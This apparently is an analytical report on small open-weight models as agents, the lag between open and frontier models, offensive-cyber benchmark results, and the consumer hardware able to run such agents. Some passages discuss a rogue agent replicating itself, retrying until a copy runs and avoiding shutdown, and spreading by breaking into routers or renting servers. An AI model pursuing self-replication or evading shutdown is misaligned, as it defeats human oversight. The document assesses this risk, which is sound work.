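A small model can search for facts that it hasn't memorized. On Humanity's Last Exam, which depends heavily on specialist knowledge, Qwen reports scores of 30.8% for Qwen3.8-27B and 40.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. But in the vulnerability study, agents without internet access found the right function in unfamiliar programs in almost every run, because they could search the source code. Some then relied on memory for the file format and got it wrong. The source code probably contained that detail too, so an instruction to look up exact formats might have prevented some of these errors.

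Tools can also take over calculations that models do unreliably. When Qwen3.8-27B could run code, its score on CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, rose from 83.7% to 90.2%. In Ellis's case, a short script could have added up the usage records without misreading a number.

Good instructions help a small model avoid mistakes that a larger one would avoid without them. Ellis sometimes showed GPT or Claude only the structure of the confidential records and had it write instructions for the local model. In one project, the local model was given detailed instructions, and it added new tools faster than human contributors did and tested its own work.

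The harness can often help an agent recover from a mistake. In the tests by Jang and colleagues, a list of valid tools nearly eliminated calls to tools the agent didn't have. In the vulnerability study, the server's reply looked the same whether a file was malformed or missed the flaw. With more specific feedback, the agents would have known which problem to fix. García-Carrasco and colleagues think better feedback is as likely to improve results as a larger model.

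Further training can reduce failures too. Bonsai 2 often got stuck in loops and solved none of the DeepSWE tasks. According to PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B*, the company then focused training on interpreting tool results, adjusting after a failed step and keeping to the objective. The resulting model, Bonsai 2.5, solved 27% of the tasks with a file of the same size. KIberblick reports that early users' results were mixed.

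### When repeated attempts help

If a model has a 40% chance of solving a task, three independent attempts give it a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are beyond the model's ability. Someone also has to recognize which attempt succeeded.

Repeated attempts can help a capable small model when its successes are easy to recognize. The 8-bit Qwen3.8-27B ran three times on each of the four harder vulnerability tasks. It succeeded in 8 of the 12 runs and solved every task at least once. Each success was easy to recognize because it produced a crash. The 4B and 9B models solved none of the four tasks in the same number of attempts.

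After several failures, starting over may work better than continuing. Of the runs that submitted anything, 48.5% succeeded with the first file. If the first failed, the second succeeded 14.8% of the time, and each later one about 3%. This drop is partly because the agents still trying mostly have harder tasks. But failed runs on those tasks used a median of 7.7 million tokens, compared with 1.0 million for successful ones, so a harness could save many of those tokens by stopping a run early and starting over.

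Programming suits this approach when good tests exist. In a forum thread that jmillikin opened on Ellis's post, one programmer describes a loop in which the model reads and writes code and the compiler checks it. A compiler catches only some errors, though, and DeepSWE's near misses show how much can still be wrong with code that runs. Results are also fairly easy to check when the task is extracting data from files, setting up a machine or operating a website. Repetition helps much less with code reviews, business judgments or open-ended research, because choosing the best of ten answers may take as much skill as writing one.

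### Three levels of usefulness

How useful a small model is as an agent depends on how much work it must do between checks. The least demanding work is a short task with a clear result, such as finding something in a set of files or making a small change that a test can check. Qwen3.5-4B is the smallest model in these studies that can do such tasks. It succeeded in 14 of its 18 runs on the easier vulnerability tasks, 11 of them with the first file. Gemma 4 E2B's failure on Raschka's programming tasks suggests that even smaller models would be useful only for simpler work.

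The next level is a project task that takes about an hour and involves many files, with tests and a person to review the result. Qwen3.8-27B can do some of these tasks, but it fails more than half of them. Kim's 2.5-bit version solves about as many DeepSWE tasks as the original and takes up 8.4 GB. Bonsai 2.5 is smaller, at 5.9 GB, but probably solves somewhat fewer. No model with far fewer than 27 billion parameters has shown comparable results, and in the vulnerability study the 4B and 9B models failed every harder run.

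At the highest level, an agent works for a day or more without supervision, notices its own mistakes and changes its plan when something unexpected happens. No model that fits on one consumer card has been shown to do this reliably. Qwen3.8-27B's low scores on Terminal-Bench 4.1 and Agents' Last Exam suggest that it can't, as does Ellis's experience with its predecessor.

A rogue agent that had to keep itself running would need many of the abilities of this highest level. In Anthropic's copying experiments, small models still made mistakes when they combined the steps. However, an agent can easily check whether a new copy is running, and it could try again after a failure. An unreliable small model might therefore succeed occasionally, as long as its failed attempts didn't lead someone to shut it down.

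## How far open models trail the frontier

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models 4 to 8 months behind the best closed ones. The best open models need a server. Models that fit on one consumer graphics card are further behind, by roughly 6 to 12 months on general tests and probably more on long agent tasks. Estimates differ mainly because researchers use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

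### Measuring a lag

Most researchers measure the lag by how long ago the frontier reached the current level of the best open model. For example, Moonshot AI released the open model Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Epoch AI gives it 151.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released five months earlier, has 153.5. By these scores, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind the frontier when it came out.

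Open and closed models rarely have exactly the same score, so researchers can date the lag from either the closed model just above the open one or the one just below. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) prefers to fit trend lines to both groups and measure the time between them. Trend lines are less sensitive to a single release, but they can hide a real jump.

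The measured lag also depends on whether it is counted from the end of training or from release. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of its Claude Mythos Preview model six weeks before the company announced it. If open developers release their models sooner after training than closed developers do, the lag would be longer when counted from the end of training.

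For people who want to run a model themselves, the important date is when they can download the weights. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, 2026, and promised the weights by November 4, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

### Public and private tests

Epoch AI compared the best open model with the earlier frontier for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found an average lag of four months. It recalculated its index many times from random samples of the benchmark results and used a generous rule for near matches, counting an open model as caught up if it scored higher than the frontier model in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring a higher score outright would lengthen the average lag to six months.

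Open models trailed the frontier by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. One reason the two averages differ is that some of the leading open models in the earlier years, such as Meta's Llama series, were American.

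The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, so that they best fit this formula:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 on CAISI's scale, and GPT-5.5, the best model tested, scores 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, scores 749.

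The results depend heavily on the test:

| Test | Type of task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing programs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
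| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matches GPT-5.5 on the last four tests but trails by 33 to 39 points on the first three. This is partly because both models solve nearly everything on some tests, such as OTIS-AIME, which leaves little room for a gap. But DeepSeek also trails by only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, where both models still fail many tasks. SWE-bench Verified is an old public benchmark, so developers can train on similar problems or accidentally include its solutions in the training data. They can't do this with PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. PortBench may also be harder, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference between the gaps on these two tests comes from familiarity with the problems.

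CAISI estimated a lag of eight months, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested about two. The longer estimate is more convincing because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA Diamond score to check that it was running the model correctly.

CAISI and Epoch AI disagree less than they appear to. Epoch AI estimates a gap of six months under the stricter rule, and says its method probably understates the gap because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, reports a similar gap of about seven months on a test that developers are unlikely to train for, which involves reasoning about photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

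### Kimi K3 and the case for a shorter lag

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, seemed at first to have almost reached the frontier. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and second on an index by Vals AI, according to Interconnects. But scaling01 shows that its lag depends on the index:

| Index | From the nearest closed models | From trend lines |
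|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. The ECI also includes subjects in which Kimi K3 is weaker, such as the difficult mathematics problems in FrontierMath, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. The ECI figures are scaling01's own calculation from the first available results, some of which came from Moonshot AI.

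Other estimates fall in the same range. Interconnects suggested three to five months. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi put the lag at at least four months, with a median guess of six, and expected the model to be worse in practice than on benchmarks.

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest case that open developers are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure, on benchmarks suited to each, how long open models took to match an early closed model of that era. That time has roughly halved with each era. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, nearly 17 months after OpenAI released that model to developers. An updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

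Three data points are too few to establish a trend, and the last depends on which frontier model is used for comparison. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because experts found it more reliable, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the agent benchmarks, and an open model took six months to pass GPT-5.2. The most recent figures, 4.8 and 6 months, agree closely with Epoch AI's, so they are better evidence of the current lag than evidence that it will fall to two months or less.

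Benchmark scores can also overstate how useful a model is. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the agent benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis' staff still prefer Fable for their daily work. They credit Anthropic's software as well as the model.

### Hacking and long tasks

Government testers pay particular attention to hacking because the lag gives defenders time to use closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become freely available.

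*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

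The lag was longer on simulated attacks. In one called The Last Ones, an agent has to get through a company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was released.

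AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell why an agent stalls. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck, either because it lacked one particular skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap but did not close it. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The simulation has no active defenders and doesn't penalize an agent for setting off alarms, so a complete success shows only that the model can attack a small, weakly defended network.

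The difference was larger when the models had to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, suggests that Kimi K3 trails the strongest closed models less in basic knowledge than in staying reliable over long operations and adapting after a setback. Small open models fail in similar ways, so long tasks seem to be a weakness of open models at every size.

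Open models improved again in the following months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), by Anthropic researchers, concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, an ability first shown by Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but an independent test supports the finding. In that test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). It worked from published security fixes that hadn't yet reached users, which is easier than finding unknown flaws.

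Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier on an index of hacking tests. GLM-5.3 isn't necessarily equal to Mythos Preview overall, because two models can both build an attack while one succeeds far more often or on much harder targets.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the newest result, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither model completed the hardest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was released about four months after Mythos 5, and its weights about five months after. AISI concludes that the lag has stayed about the same since July while open models have become more capable. Moonshot AI says it reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing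 the weights, so the model may lag further on that skill than on moving through a network.

These comparisons give each model the same number of tokens, which puts cheap models at a disadvantage. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts would help if DeepSeek succeeded occasionally, but not if it always got stuck at the same step.

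### The best model that fits on one graphics card

Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that can run on a single gaming card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. It included models of up to 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and up to 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090. It fitted one trend line to the best of these models and another to frontier models, then measured the average distance between the lines. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers.

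Developers of small models often optimize them for particular benchmarks, which may explain why the lag was longest when people judged the answers. Epoch AI warns that the lag may also be somewhat longer in everyday use.

The estimate also assumed a context of only 8,000 tokens, which is far too short for most agents. Newer models have largely removed that limitation. Epoch AI allowed 6.6 GiB (7.1 GB) for the cache, and Qwen3.8-27B can store 92,000 tokens in less memory than that.

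That estimate dates from August 2025, and Epoch AI's list of research up to October 2026 contains no newer one. Epoch's ECI scores allow a rough update. The hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model small enough to run on one card at 4 bits, came out in February 2026 and scores 144.9. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 147.3, so the Qwen model was at least ten months behind. The Qwen score has a wide margin of error, from about 141 to 151, but the ten-month lag is near the upper end of the earlier range.

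The same scores show that a small model can come close to much larger open ones on general tests. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 3 points below Kimi K2.5, the best open model at the time, and 12 below Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best closed one.

Small open models trail large ones by more on long agent tasks. On DeepSWE, even a 1-bit version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solves far more tasks than Qwen3.8-27B. Small models' strengths are uneven, so a single number describes them poorly. A reasonable estimate is that they trail the frontier by ten to twelve months in general ability, less in skills their developers have concentrated on, and more in knowledge and unsupervised work.

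### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months doesn't show how much better the frontier models are. For that, it has to be combined with the speed of progress:

gap in ability ≈ lag × frontier progress per month

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the two years before its analysis as in the two years before that. Progress may have accelerated again in 2026. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to 159 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points per month. Claude Fable 5.2 then reached 174 in November, or about 2.2 points per month since April. Bogaart and colleagues describe that score as above the earlier trend. A model six months behind trails by about 7 points at the earlier rate and 13 at the later one. These figures are approximate because Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results arrive, and one unusually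 good model can distort the rate over a few months.

The gap in hours can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. One common measure of agents is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. According to scaling01, the frontier's time horizon doubles about every four months. At that rate, an open model eight months behind has a quarter of the frontier's time horizon. If the frontier is at four hours, the open model is at one. Eight months later they are at 16 and four, and the difference has grown from 3 hours to 12.

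Acceleration also makes it harder to predict when an open model will match today's frontier. scaling01 estimates from trend lines that Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's level on the ECI in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. That is nearly twice the backward-looking lag of about six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results compared with those of the newer Mythos 5 suggest that Chinese models may catch up sooner than this, at least in attacks on networks.

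A wide gap in ability between frontier and open models helps defenders who use frontier models. But breaking into an old router or installing a model on a rented server doesn't get harder just because frontier models improve. Once an open model can do these things reliably, how far it trails the frontier makes little difference to whether it can spread.

### The densing law

The hardware needed for a given level of ability has fallen quickly. According to the "densing law", from a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. The study covered 51 open models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

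In the conference talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicts that by late 2027 one RTX 5090, with 32 GB of memory, will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. Osman expects this to be a future model with far fewer parameters, because GLM-5.2 has 744 billion, too many to fit on the card.

The densing law gives almost the same date:

months = 3.5 × log₂(parameters now ÷ parameters that fit)

At three and a half months per halving, going from 744 billion parameters to 27 billion takes 4.8 halvings, or about 17 months. Osman's estimate is 17 to 18. For Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, the same calculation gives 23 months, or the middle of 2028. A 27-billion-parameter model can also run on a 16 GB card if its owner compresses the weights to 3 bits and the cache to 8. With 4-bit weights, the card would need a model about half that size, which would take another three and a half months.

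Some recent models have improved even faster than the law predicts. Qwen3-235B-A22B, from July 2025, scores 145.8 on the ECI. Seven months later, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored within a point of that with less than a sixth as many parameters, while the law predicts it would need a quarter as many. But this is only one pair of models from one company, and both scores have wide margins of error.

There are good reasons to doubt that the law will hold for agents. The study tested base models, which have had no training as assistants or agents, on short public benchmarks. Developers have had years to collect training text that resembles the benchmark questions, so part of the apparent gain may come from training on similar questions. None of the five tests requires a model to work through 150 tool calls or recover from a mistake.

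It is also unclear whether to count total or active parameters in a mixture of experts. Osman compares Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with the later Qwen3.6-27B, which does better on some programming tests with about a fifteenth as many total parameters. The smaller model needs much less memory but more computation per token, because it is dense and uses all 27 billion parameters for each token, while the larger one uses 17 billion. The larger model still does better in several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning.

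The halving can't continue indefinitely. After two more years at this rate, a model with 230 million parameters would match today's Qwen3.8-27B. At 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, it could store at most 58 megabytes of facts, and a model that small seems unlikely to keep all the larger one's skills.

Osman's evidence is mostly personal experience. In December 2025, Osman predicted that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would run on one RTX PRO 6000, a 96 GB workstation card. Osman says this came true by March but doesn't name a benchmark. Osman runs a company that helps customers use AI on their own hardware.

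The prediction for late 2027 looks plausible on general tests, and perhaps cautious, since small models have recently trailed the best open ones by less than a year. It is less certain for long tasks, where model size still seems to matter. If it did hold for those tasks, a gaming PC could by then run an agent that gets about a third of the way through The Last Ones, as GLM-5.2 does now.

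## Running agents on consumer devices

Most gaming PCs can run some kind of agent, but only about 3% have a graphics card with enough memory to hold Qwen3.8-27B, quantized to 4 bits, with a long context. Other household machines have more memory, but most read it slowly.

### Memory, bandwidth and price

The table below gives manufacturers' figures for typical hardware, with rough values for phones and laptops. The power figures are maximums, and those for graphics cards leave out the rest of the PC. "Full reads" is memory bandwidth divided by memory capacity, which is how many times per second the machine can read its entire memory.

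| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | Full reads per second | Power | US price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end phone | 12 GB | about 70 GB/s | 6 | about 5 W | – |
| Ordinary laptop | 16 or 32 GB | about 90 GB/s | 3 to 6 | about 30 W | – |
| RTX 5050 | 8 GB | 320 GB/s | 40 | 130 W | $420 (October 2026) |
| RTX 5070 | 12 GB | 672 GB/s | 56 | 250 W | $549 (2025 launch) |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 960 GB/s | 60 | 360 W | $2,000 (October 2026) |
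| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 42 | 450 W | $1,599 (2022 launch) |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 56 | 575 W | $6,599 (November 2026) |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 19 | 600 W | about $8,500 |
| Mini PC with AMD Strix Halo | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 2 | 120 W | $1,999 (2025 launch) |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 2 | 240 W | $3,999 (2025 launch) |
| Apple Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 512 GB | 819 GB/s | 1.6 | 480 W | $9,499 (2025 launch) |

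The late-2026 prices come from TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) for the RTX 5050, Stockton's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (2026) for the RTX 5080, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* for the RTX 5090. The RTX PRO 6000 price is calculated from the cost per gigabyte in *NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 (Blackwell)*, a wiki page by the hosting company Pulsed Media. Memory has become much more expensive since 2025, so a buyer today would probably pay more than the launch prices.

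If a dense model fills a machine's memory, it can't write more tokens per second than the number of times the machine can read its entire memory in a second. An RTX 5090 can therefore run any model it can hold at a useful speed, but a DGX Spark is too slow for some of the models it can hold. The 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model, fits in 48 GB, according to *RTX 4090 vs RTX 5090 vs RTX PRO 6000* (Trifonov, 2025). Its weights take up about 35 GB, which the DGX Spark can read fewer than eight times per second. Writing 100,000 tokens would take at least three and a half hours on the DGX Spark and at least 33 minutes on an RTX PRO 6000. A 100 GB dense model would also fit on the DGX Spark, but it would take more than ten hours to write the same number of tokens.

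Mixture-of-experts models need less memory bandwidth than other models of the same size because they use only some of their parameters for each token. vLLM (2026) publishes a tested recipe for running Nemotron 3 Super on the DGX Spark in Nvidia's 4-bit format. The model has about 120 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token, so the machine reads about 7 GB per token and could generate up to 40 tokens per second.

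### Which model fits on which device

The next table matches devices to models for one agent with a 92,000-token context. The totals include 1 GB of working space. A single agent usually reaches 50% to 80% of the upper limit.

| Device | Model | Memory needed | Upper limit, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with 32 GB | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 4.5 bits | 23 GB | 25 |
| RTX 5050 (8 GB) | Qwen3.5-4B, 4.5 bits | 6 GB | 60 |
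| RTX 5070 (12 GB) | Qwen3.8-27B, 2 bits, 8-bit cache | 11.0 GB | 69 |
| RTX 5080 (16 GB) | Qwen3.8-27B, 3 bits, 8-bit cache | 14.3 GB | 73 |
| RTX 4090 (24 GB) | Qwen3.8-27B, 4 bits | 20.7 GB | 52 |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | Qwen3.8-27B, 4 bits | 20.7 GB | 92 |
| DGX Spark (128 GB) | Qwen3.8 Flash Next, 4 bits | 89 GB plus cache | 90, less with a long context |
| Mac Studio (512 GB) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 4 bits | 375 GB | 100 |

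Phones are missing from this table because they are poorly suited to long tasks. Gemma 4 E2B takes up 2.6 GB at 4 bits, which fits easily, and a phone's memory is fast enough that the model could generate about 60 tokens per second in a short chat. But a phone that sustained a trillion operations per second would need seven minutes to process 92,000 tokens of input, not counting the attention computation. The model is also bad at finding information in long texts.

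On a laptop with 16 GB of RAM, the operating system and a browser may leave 10 GB free, enough to run Qwen3.5-4B at no more than about 17 tokens per second. A laptop with 32 GB can hold Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which did as well as the dense Qwen3.6-27B on the harder vulnerability tasks. At 12 to 20 tokens per second, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would take one and a half to two and a half hours to write 100,000 tokens.

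An 8 GB graphics card is too small for Qwen3.8-27B with this context. Even the ternary Bonsai 2.5 needs about 10 GB, including the cache and working space. However, a gaming PC with such a card and 32 GB of RAM can run Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much better agent than one that fits entirely on the card, by keeping the model's experts in RAM and the cache on the card. Reading 1.7 GB of weights from RAM and 1.9 GB of cache from an RTX 5050 takes about 25 milliseconds per token, which allows up to 40 tokens per second.

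A 12 GB graphics card can run Qwen3.8-27B, but only at a precision so low that it solves about a quarter fewer DeepSWE tasks than the original model. A 16 GB card can hold the 3-bit version, which did as well as the original in Kim's tests. Memory beyond 16 GB mainly allows a 16-bit cache, a longer context or a second agent.

A graphics card's memory matters more than its age. In *A six-year-old NVIDIA RTX 3090*, Hetzscholdt (2026) reports running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B at 144 tokens per second on a 24 GB card from 2020. The model and its software took up 13.6 GB. This is a single measurement in a chat program, from a blog post that ChatGPT helped write. GPT-OSS 20B also uses fewer than 4 billion parameters per token. Qwen3.8-27B would run at less than 50 tokens per second on the same card with a long context.

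MoE models also ran faster than dense models in tests on unified-memory machines. AMD's Strix Halo ran an MoE model about seven times as fast as a dense 27B model of similar size. The Mac Studio can hold by far the strongest model in the table.

### A workstation with two cards

The web development company Caktus bought a workstation in May 2026 to keep client code on its own network. The company runs both a dense model and a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model on it. McNulty and Copeland write that the workstation has a 16-core AMD processor, 96 GB of RAM, a 4 TB solid-state disk and a 1,600-watt power supply.

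| | RTX PRO 6000 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 32 GB |
| Power limit | 500 W | 400 W |
| Model | Qwen3.8-27B, 8 bits | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, about 4.5 bits |
| Cache | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Maximum context | 262,144 tokens | 262,144 tokens |
| Simultaneous requests | up to 16 | 1 |

The company's 200 to 250 tokens per second must come mainly from the MoE model. The dense model's weights take up 27 GB at 8 bits, so its card can read them at most 66 times per second. Speculative decoding might double that rate, which would still be well short of 200.

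The larger card has room for 16 agents with 92,000 tokens of context each, which would need about 80 GB. At the full context length, only about seven would fit.

Together, the two cards have as much memory as a DGX Spark, and each reads its own memory more than six times as fast. But Caktus doesn't combine the cards to run one larger model.

Agents with unrestricted permissions run only in isolated virtual machines, without access to client code or live systems. McNulty and Copeland warn that building and maintaining this setup takes time and won't suit everyone. The setup has also become expensive to copy, since the two cards alone would cost about $15,000 at the prices above.

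### How many of these machines exist

The best public data on home graphics cards comes from Valve, which surveys the computers of its Steam game store's users every month. The figures below come from Steam (2025), tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* and HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026).

| Graphics memory | November 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
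| 8 GB | 33.4% | 25.3% | 35.0% |
| 12 GB | 19.2% | 12.9% | 20.8% |
| 16 GB | 8.1% | 25.9% | 17.1% |
| 24 GB | 2.2% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| 32 GB | 0.6% | – | – |

Players can't have changed their cards this quickly. According to Tom's Hardware, Valve admitted early in 2026 that it had misreported memory on some systems and changed how it counts. HotHardware suspects that the July figure for 16 GB includes many machines with integrated graphics, which share the system's RAM, because the most popular cards had only 8 or 12 GB. *Steam Hardware Survey* (Judd, 2026) says the November swings also look like a sampling error or another change in detection.

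In November 2025, the RTX 3090, RTX 4090, RTX 5090 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX, all with at least 24 GB of memory, were together in 2.1% of Steam computers. That fits the 2.8% in the memory table, since rarer cards make up the rest. The July figure of 5.4% is therefore probably far too high.

Converting these shares into numbers of machines requires an estimate of how many graphics boards are in use. Peddie counts 12.0 million boards shipped in the third quarter of 2025 (*Global add-in board market*, 2025) and 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026 (*Q2'26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*), so annual sales are a little under 50 million. The older report forecasts 152 million boards in use in 2029, and the newer one forecasts 193 million in 2030. If today's number lies in that range and 3% of boards have 24 GB or more, about 5 million boards have that much memory. Between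 17 and 37 million would have at least 16 GB, depending on which November survey is more accurate.

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Steam's percentages include laptops, few of which have that much graphics memory, so the share among desktop boards should be higher. But some boards are in offices or old computers that never run Steam.

Most PCs have no separate graphics card. Peddie's *Q3’25 PC GPU shipments increased by 2.5% from last quarter* reports that 76.6 million graphics processors of all kinds shipped that quarter, most of them built into the main processor. It forecasts that only one in four PCs will have a separate graphics card over the next five years.

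Unified-memory computers are harder to count. Apple stopped publishing Mac unit sales in 2018, and most Macs have far less memory than the configurations suited to large MoEs. Computers with that much memory were rare among gamers in November 2025, when only 0.6% of Steam users' computers had more than 64 GB of RAM.

### Memory prices in 2026

Graphics cards became 35% more expensive in three months, according to TechSpot, which compares the cheapest card in stock in ten countries. The RTX 5080 costs twice its list price and the RTX 5090 more than three times. In early November, *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month* (Leong, 2026) reported that Nvidia's list prices might also rise by up to $500.

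The rising price of the memory chips on graphics cards is a major cause of higher GPU prices, according to Bendle's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026). SK hynix, one of the main memory producers, has sold its capacity through 2029, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Visszatért a 16 GB RAM és az RTX 3060 a Steamre* (2026), so prices may stay high for years.

Memory costs the most per gigabyte on the best graphics cards. An RTX 5050 costs about $53 per gigabyte and an RTX 5090 about $206. Someone who wants to run agents cheaply therefore has a strong reason to choose a smaller card and compress the model further.

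Early in 2026, Peddie expected sales of PCs and graphics boards to fall by almost 10% over the year because customers were putting off replacements, I-Connect007 reported. Sales of graphics boards then rose by 10% in the second quarter, and sales of expensive cards rose especially sharply. Peddie attributes this to people hurrying to buy before prices went up again. Card makers are returning to the RTX 3060, a 12 GB card from 2021. It can read 360 GB per second from its memory, so it could run the 2-bit Qwen3.8-27B at 37 tokens per second at most.

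RAM upgrades seem to have almost stopped. The share of Steam computers with 32 GB rose only from 37.0% in November 2025 to 37.4% in November 2026, after growing by a full point in November 2025 alone. Tom's Hardware's *Steam Survey shockwaves felt as proportion of 32GB RAM systems drops* describes a fall of more than 5 percentage points in October. Few people take memory out of a working computer, so most of that drop probably comes from who happened to answer the survey, and comparing the same month in two years is more reliable. If upgrades have almost stopped, better compression will do more than new hardware to increase the number of homes that can run a capable agent.

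### Running all day

A home computer that can run an agent for an hour may not be able to run one around the clock, because its owner may want it for something else. A game and a 14 GB model won't fit together on a 16 GB graphics card, so one of them has to stop or move into slower memory. Reloading the model's weights from a fast disk takes only a couple of seconds, but the machine also has to process the agent's whole context again unless the software saved the cache.

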